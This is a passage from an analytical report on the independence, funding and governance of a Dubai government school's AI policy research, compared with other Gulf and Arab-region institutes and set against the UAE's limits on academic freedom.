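| Dubai Future Foundation | Crown prince of Dubai chairs its board | Executive survey with IBM | Oversees Dubai's own AI centre | Finds gaps in organisations' AI governance |
| ICAIRE | Linked to SDAIA; may take donations and charge fees | Policy guidance, courses, glossary | UNESCO; meetings with specialists from seven Arab countries | Praises its host |
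| Middle East Institute | Non-profit; accepts donations | Plan for a shared Gulf AI stack | Partner in ESCWA's report | Mostly concerned with strategy, security and resources |
| Access to Knowledge for Development Center | Part of a university | Director co-wrote ESCWA's report | ESCWA | Shares in ESCWA's general warning about surveillance |

The institutes' intended readers seem to explain more of these differences than ownership does. The Dubai Future Foundation writes for executives who are buying AI systems, ICAIRE for diplomats and officials, and the Middle East Institute largely for people interested in American policy. None of these readers is likely to ask for a study of how Gulf police forces use AI. The institutes' official partnerships, like the school's, are better evidence of access than of influence.

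### Two plans for the Arab region

ESCWA's report, usually called "AI Futures", is the closest match to the school's February 2026 roadmap, because both address the whole Arab region. Steven Kenney of the Middle East Institute was the lead author. His co-authors, besides Rizk, came from the American University of Beirut, IE University in Madrid and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

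Kenney and his co-authors used strategic foresight, which means working out several possible futures to decide what to do now. They describe three directions that AI could take in the region over 10 to 20 years, and stress that countries can combine them. They relied on published research and interviews with nine named experts, whereas the school drew on its company survey and interviews. The school knows more about what companies want today, while ESCWA pays more attention to what governments might want AI to achieve.

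The two groups also share contacts. Lama Arabiat of Jordan's digital ministry, whom the school thanks as a contributor, appears to be among ESCWA's interviewees. The school launched its survey at a forum it hosted with ESCWA, according to MBRSG (2025). Agreement between the two groups is therefore not entirely independent confirmation.

One of ESCWA's pathways is to adapt technology from abroad to local needs. Kenney and his co-authors question the fashion for "sovereign AI", in which a country builds its own models and infrastructure. They argue that this could take money from other vital work, and that countries unable to afford it might wrongly conclude that no other investment in AI is worthwhile. They extend the warning to wealthy countries. The school takes a similar view. Alkhoudi and colleagues advise MENA countries to solve specific regional problems rather than compete to build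 general-purpose models. Both pieces of advice are hard to reconcile with the UAE's plan for five gigawatts of computing, although neither is aimed at it.

The second pathway is to develop Arabic-language AI and use it to preserve cultural heritage, and the third is to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The main recommendations in IE University's *AI Policy Pathways for the Arab Region* are a regional fund for cultural heritage, a network of researchers on sustainable agriculture, training in open-source AI and closer ties between the region's technology sectors. A few willing ministries could start on most of these without changing the law. The school's roadmap is more ambitious about rules. MBRSG presents AI governance as a matter of digital sovereignty and calls for alignment across borders, which would require governments to agree on much more.

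ESCWA's report is more direct about surveillance. It explains that AI can analyse video to identify people and their behaviour in real time, which helps to detect threats, and that many people fear governments will use the same systems for repression. It also warns that predictive policing can reinforce racial profiling and that AI products may collect personal information without consent. But these points take up only a small part of an introductory discussion of risks, which names no Arab government.

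In its summary of the roadmap, the school mentions mechanisms for responsible AI but not surveillance or human rights. In the school's survey report, however, Alkhoudi and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging service Signal, on the danger that AI agents will need access to almost everything on a person's device. This is a real privacy problem, though it concerns commercial products more than the state. They also ask who decides which "national values" developers build into AI, and who is left out, which is a pointed question for a government school to raise.

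The paper's treatment of facial recognition is weaker. More than 15% of the firms said that current policy put some of their ideas off limits, and the paper suggests that ethical guidelines might, for example, prevent the use of facial recognition in public spaces. It presents this as a loss to companies, but the same rule protects the people whose faces the cameras would scan. A survey of companies was unlikely to capture their view, and the school would need to consult residents or civil society groups to hear it.

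### Why old rankings are little help

TRENDS still advertises that the University of Pennsylvania ranked it among the world's top ten emerging research institutions. The university's index, once the best-known ranking of think tanks, ended after its director, James McGann, died in 2021. It relied heavily on nominations and votes from people in and around the field. Thousands of institutes were eligible, and few voters could have read much of their work, so many voters probably chose names they knew.

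Conferences and publicity build that kind of reputation more easily than careful research does, which favours institutes with money. The ranking is also too old to cover any of the AI work discussed here. TRENDS's other honours include a prize from a UAE ministry and a Guinness World Record for the largest scientific research event, which reflects its ability to organise events more than the quality of its research.

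### Where the school is stronger

The school's clearest advantage is its regular contact with the officials it teaches. In February 2026 it launched a free online course in Arabic on AI and digital transformation in government, developed with Oxford and UNESCO (MBRSG, 2026). ICAIRE also offers training in Arabic, and its UNESCO status may help it compete for the same students. But the school's existing courses give it a head start.

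Fadi Salem and Salma Alkhoudi presented the school's research at a 2025 academy for MENA regulators, according to Google's *Powering Responsible AI Policy Across MENA* (2025). Google ran the academy and its philanthropic arm had paid for the study they presented, so the invitation is not independent evidence of the work's quality.

Foreign researchers can reach senior officials too. Peter Zemsky of the business school INSEAD led a study of AI in the UAE government that drew on interviews with them. INSEAD's *New research reveals how UAE rethinking AI government* attributes failures in carrying out AI projects to scattered data, a shortage of people who understand both policy and technology, and governance that lagged behind deployment, and only rarely to the models. These findings are more useful to a ministry than most general statements of AI ethics, and the school, which teaches many officials,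 would have been well placed to produce them.

The school's survey data is also unusual because it records the complaints of small firms in ten countries, though its sample is uneven. The Dubai Future Foundation's survey, by contrast, reflects the views of senior executives. With GRASP and its proposal for a UAE safety institute, the school has also examined the dangers of advanced AI in more depth than the other five institutes have in their main publications.

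Other institutes are better suited to some of the work. ICAIRE can use UNESCO's name to bring governments together, and the Dubai Future Foundation can test ideas through the AI centre it oversees. The Middle East Institute can publish an analysis of how Gulf data centres fared under attack without answering to the governments that are building them.

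## Who controls and pays for the research

The school answers to the government that owns it. The Executive Council of Dubai forms its board and approves its internal structure, and the council's chairman, Sheikh Hamdan, appointed its chief executive. Technology companies and foundations pay for some of the research. No public evidence shows that any of them has changed, delayed or blocked one of the school's AI reports, but the public record does show who could do so and which subjects the researchers do not cover.

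### The trustees and the chief executive

The school's legal basis is Law No. 3 of 2012, which Sheikh Mohammed issued as ruler of Dubai. Anwar Gargash, then minister of state for foreign affairs, chaired the first board under that law. According to MBRSG's *Dubai School of Government Holds First Meeting of New Board of Trustees*, the other members included the federal ministers of foreign trade, economy and education, and the heads of Dubai's health authority and of Dubai Holding, the ruler's investment group. Two businessmen represented the private sector.

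The board that Sheikh Hamdan formed in June 2024 has less political weight and closer ties to Dubai's civil service. Whoever is director-general of the Dubai Government Human Resources Department chairs it. The council's General Secretariat, the Dubai Digital Authority, the school's chief executive and three members appointed by name also have seats, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues decision on Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government’s Board of Trustees* (2024). The Digital Authority is responsible for the emirate's digital services, so it helps oversee a school that might need to criticise its use of AI.

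The school is increasingly a training college, so putting the head of human resources in charge makes sense, though it would look odd at a research institute. In December 2020 Sheikh Mohammed dissolved the Dubai Institute for Human Resource Development and transferred its property, staff and budget to the school, as Gulf News reported. Another law in the same package replaced the article of the 2012 law that covers some of the school's mandates. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues legislations aimed at enhancing efficiency and flexibility* (2020) presents the package as administrative reform, and nothing suggests that the government was targeting the school's research. But the announcement didn't include the article's new wording or the size of the budget, which would both help show how much of the school's work the government directs.

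Sheikh Hamdan appointed the chief executive, Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, by decree. Al Marri came from the Dubai Police Academy, where he taught and directed strategic planning. His duties include monitoring the school's activities under policies set by the trustees and the government. In MBRSG's *Dr Ali Sebaa Al Marri Appointed Executive President*, he said the school would support the government's performance and "promote the achievements of the UAE’s government globally". These aims can conflict. For example, a study showing why a ministry's AI project failed would help the government perform better without promoting its achievements.

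The council also controls the school's internal structure. In November 2016 it approved a new structure, replacing one it had approved earlier that year, and authorised the chief executive to set the powers of each unit (Dubai Media Office, 2016). The Policy Research Department therefore has little formal protection from a reorganisation that its researchers oppose.

Government appointments are common at public universities elsewhere. Governors choose the boards of many American state universities, and professors there still criticise those governors. These professors are protected mostly by tenure, faculty bodies with real powers, and courts that will hear a dismissed professor's case. The Dubai school has had at least one internal body that gave faculty a role. In 2012 the trustees authorised Gargash to form a school board that would include the dean and some of the faculty. This gave academics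 a voice in running the school, but the chairman of the trustees was to choose which academics served on the board.

### A mission tied to national plans

MBRSG describes the Policy Research Department's mission as aligned with the UAE's National Agenda 2021 and Centennial plans, along with regional reform objectives and global norms. This alignment still leaves room for criticism, because national plans set broad goals, such as a more diverse economy, and a researcher can share a goal while arguing that the policy is failing. In the same description, MBRSG says the department's job includes evaluating and reviewing existing government policies.

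A department aligned with the federal plan to hand half of government work to AI agents can easily study how to train staff or buy safer systems. It would find it harder to question the plan itself, for example by recommending that ministries slow down or that some decisions stay with people permanently.

### Who pays, and on what terms

The school and its partners usually disclose who funded a project, but they say less about how much the funder gave and what it received in return.

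| Funder | What the money was for | Amount published | Terms published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Dubai | Budget inherited from the dissolved training institute | None in the 2020 announcement | Transfer by law |
| Google.org | Surveys of AI and digital firms | None in the two survey reports | Disclaimer about the authors' views |
| Future of Life Institute | Part of GRASP | None in its highlighted grants for 2024 and 2025 | None in those lists |
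| Ford Foundation | Preparatory work for an Arab social science council, 2007–09 | $140,000 in two grants | Purpose and dates |

The Ford Foundation's grants from 2007 and 2008 had nothing to do with AI, but they show how little effort disclosure takes. Readers can see that the school received $90,000 in July 2007 to host a steering committee and help design the new council, and that the foundation gave another $50,000 in 2008 to finish the preparations.

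Google.org paid for the surveys through its Digital Futures Fund. Google announced the fund in 2023 with $20 million for think tanks and universities, and Brookings and MIT were among the first recipients. The collaboration began in June 2024, when the school launched the regional survey, according to Aletihad's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, Google collaborate to empower AI SMEs* (2024).

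Both survey reports carry the same disclaimer. Alkhoudi and colleagues describe themselves as "independent researchers at the MBRSG Policy Research Department" and state that their views are not necessarily those of the school or Google.org. Their claim to independence is overstated, since one of the three, Fadi Salem, runs the department. The statement about their views is useful because it lets them publish conclusions that the school and Google.org might not endorse, and because readers can see from it that Google.org paid for the work.

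A disclaimer cannot show who chose the questions, whether Google saw a draft, or whether anyone had the right to stop publication. Only the grant agreement could settle those points. Some funders publish a commitment on editorial control. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*, for example, states that the institute has no editorial control over the reporting of "Unmasking AI", an initiative it supports. A similar statement about the Google.org grant would be more informative than the disclaimer. The disclaimer also conflicts with how MBRSG launched the regional study in December 2025, when it called the study the school's own new report.

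### Do the recommendations suit Google?

Google has a commercial interest in how Arab governments regulate AI. It hosted the 2025 academy for regulators at its London offices, and one of the two tracks was about cloud computing, which it sells. Google concluded from that track that policies must evolve for cloud computing to reach its full potential. Another theme was using tools that run on Gemini, Google's own AI model, to assess national AI strategies and align them with best practice.

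The school's recommendations fit Google's position fairly well. According to Digital Watch's *WS #100 Integrating the Global South in Global AI Governance*, Martin Roeske, a director at Google's Middle East business, has argued that uncertainty about regulation holds back private involvement in AI more than a lack of regulation does. Alkhoudi and colleagues also want clearer rules, simpler compliance and more consistency between countries, which a company selling the same cloud service in several countries would welcome.

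Small firms in the survey would also benefit from clear rules, however. About 63% reported that uncertainty over regulation limited their efforts to put AI ethics into practice. Clear rules can also be strict, and the same authors argue that strong ethical and safety guardrails support competitiveness in the long run. The agreement with Google on this point is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Market power is a better test because Google's interests there differ from those of small AI firms. Alkhoudi and colleagues criticise large technology companies, warning that a few firms control most AI platforms, datasets and patents, and that big companies can influence rules that smaller ones must follow. Their advice against competing to build general-purpose models does little to promote Gemini. A funder that controlled the text closely would probably have softened some of this.

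The criticism fades in the UAE report's recommendations. None of its five main policy directions deals with market power, such as the terms on which start-ups rent computing from a few large suppliers. Instead, the report recommends that the government provide compute credits, which help start-ups but can end up as revenue for those suppliers. It also describes Hub71+ AI, an Abu Dhabi programme for AI start-ups, as an excellent model of public-private partnership. Alkhoudi and colleagues list Google among the programme's partners, but do not remind readers there that Google's philanthropic arm is paying for their research.

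Google may have had its greatest influence before the writing began, through the choice of whom to survey. Surveying AI companies about what governments should do for them tends to produce recommendations that those companies like. If the same money had paid for a survey of people turned down for a loan or a job by AI systems, the recommendations would probably have been different, even with the same authors and complete editorial freedom.

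### Safety money and local money

The Future of Life Institute's support for GRASP raises a similar question, because the institute has an interest in governments taking extreme risks seriously. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Neither its *2024 Grants* page nor its list for 2025 includes a project that matches GRASP, but both cover only some of its grants, and many others went through separate calls for proposals.

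GRASP's categories reflect the institute's concerns. According to *AI safety solutions mapping*, the project built on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of risks. The repository places competition between AI developers in a broader category of social and economic harms, and dangerous AI goals in another on system safety. GRASP has separate categories for development races and loss of control. This choice need not have come from the funder, because it is reasonable for a project on advanced AI and the French centre CeSIA designed the classification.

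The project leader's interests are easier to identify, because MBRSG discloses that Cyrus Hodes is a partner in an AI investment fund. The article on the OECD site presents the map as a way for start-ups to find market opportunities and for investors to survey the field. If a fund partner helps decide which safety methods appear on the map, readers should be able to check whether any come from companies the fund has backed. GRASP could easily allow this by noting such links beside each entry.

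The school also has research programmes with Microsoft and Meta, and a Dubai Future Foundation programme supports its AI Atlas project. More corporate partners would make the school less dependent on Google, but these companies share Google's interest in many questions of regulation. Money from the foundation would not reduce the school's dependence on Dubai's government, because Sheikh Hamdan chairs both the foundation's board and the council that appoints the school's trustees. The foundation awards some of its research money by competition, and in one round it chose 24 projects from 374, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation announces funding for 24 research projects from 13 universities*. Such competition protects somewhat against favouritism, but less against a preference for safe subjects.

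The school's index of countries' economic diversity carries a more obvious risk. MBRSG invites companies and organisations to sponsor it with cash or contributions in kind. The index uses only quantitative data and no opinion surveys, which makes it harder to manipulate, but someone still has to choose the indicators and their weights, and the UAE cares a great deal about its ranking.

### What researchers in the UAE can say

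Anyone who publishes in the UAE is subject to a 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime, which provides for up to five years in prison for posting material online with intent to mock the state or its institutions or damage their reputation. A careful study showing that a police algorithm flags innocent people should not meet that description, but a researcher could not be sure that a prosecutor would agree.

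Academics have reasons to be cautious. In 2013 the London School of Economics (LSE) cancelled a conference in Dubai on the Arab uprisings, citing restrictions on its content, and the authorities refused entry to an LSE researcher. The foreign ministry defended the refusal by pointing to his views on Bahrain's monarchy. Gargash, a minister there, had begun a three-year term in 2012 as chairman of the Mohammed bin Rashid School's trustees. In 2018 the authorities arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had researched the country's security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, which he denied, and the president pardoned him days later.

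The penalties for political dissent are also severe. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of activists and government critics that Human Rights Watch condemned as unfair. The UAE has for years been among the lowest-scoring countries in the Academic Freedom Index, which uses country experts' assessments of factors such as freedom to research and teach and university autonomy.

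These judgements concern the country as a whole, and the index does not rate individual institutions. A government school could have more freedom than the national score implies because officials trust it, or less because they run it. None of the cases above involved the school or research on AI, but they show what a researcher in Dubai might reasonably fear. That fear can shape a report without anyone giving an order. Outsiders may not be able to detect its influence, because a researcher who never proposes a study of police cameras, for example, leaves no rejected draft.

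### What the reports criticise and what they leave out

The UAE survey report is the best place to look for such caution, because it covers the school's own country, but it does contain criticism. Alkhoudi and colleagues report that start-ups still struggle to raise money at the early and expansion stages, that firms find some rules ambiguous, and that the country needs clearer AI laws. They want the local and federal frameworks for AI and data to be aligned. They also argue that the country should do more than keep building foundation models, although these models are a source of national pride.

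Nearly all of this criticism concerns the cost of doing business. One example is the complaint about restricted internet calls and virtual private networks, which does not mention the telecoms regulator. It also does not discuss the use of virtual private networks to keep browsing private or reach blocked websites.

The school's report freely names public bodies when it has something good to say about them. It credits Digital Dubai with unified data platforms and the financial free zones with letting companies test AI under supervision. When it describes problems, it usually refers to the "ecosystem" or the "regulatory environment" instead of the responsible body, so a minister reading it often couldn't tell who should fix them.

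The report's clearest weakness is its treatment of policing. Alkhoudi and colleagues cite research on the dangers of prediction algorithms in the public sector, but a few pages later they list predictive policing and AI-assisted surveillance among Dubai's achievements in public safety. They write that the city's AI deployments improve efficiency and citizen satisfaction, but give no figures for either in that passage. They do not ask how often the systems make mistakes or how a resident could challenge one, although the research they cited gave them good reason to.

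They also assure readers that AI applications in sensitive areas such as policing are reviewed for compliance with national guidelines, but they do not identify the reviewer or cite a completed review. The same passage quotes praise for the UAE's commitment to ethics without attributing it to anyone. A peer reviewer would probably have asked for a source in both places.

The study of start-ups discusses the police, which it did not have to do, but includes only the benefits. There is a large local programme to study, since Dubai Police has run Oyoon, a network of cameras linked to AI, since 2018. The regional report goes further on privacy and on who defines "national values", but it does not apply either point to a particular government.

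The proposal for an independent ethics council is bold for the UAE, which has few public bodies independent of its rulers. The case for it rests mainly on trust, adoption and growth. That may be good tactics, because a government that wants to lead the world in AI is more likely to accept oversight as a means to that goal than as a limit on its power. But this argument gives no reason to keep the council when its findings slow adoption.

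Outside partners make some of the school's work more independent. Experts from RAND, an American research organisation, and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, help review GRASP, according to *AI safety solutions mapping*. They can object to a weak entry without risking a job in Dubai. The journal article on Gulf AI strategies that Melodena Stephens wrote with academics outside the UAE was peer reviewed, and it is more openly critical than the survey reports because it discusses ethicswashing and civil society. Reviewers can catch an unsupported claim about policing, but they cannot make up for a lack of research on topics that nobody proposes to study.

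The strongest defence of the school's state ties is that they give it access. Officials may talk frankly to researchers they already know, and a ministry may accept criticism from a government school that it would dismiss from a foreign campaign group. The survey reports benefited from this kind of access, but it also makes their independence harder to judge. The reports thank contributors from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, and from Sharjah's research and technology park, and the UAE report praises both institutions. The praise may be deserved, but the reports do not explain what each contributor did, so readers cannot tell whether they supplied facts, commented on drafts or simply attended a workshop.
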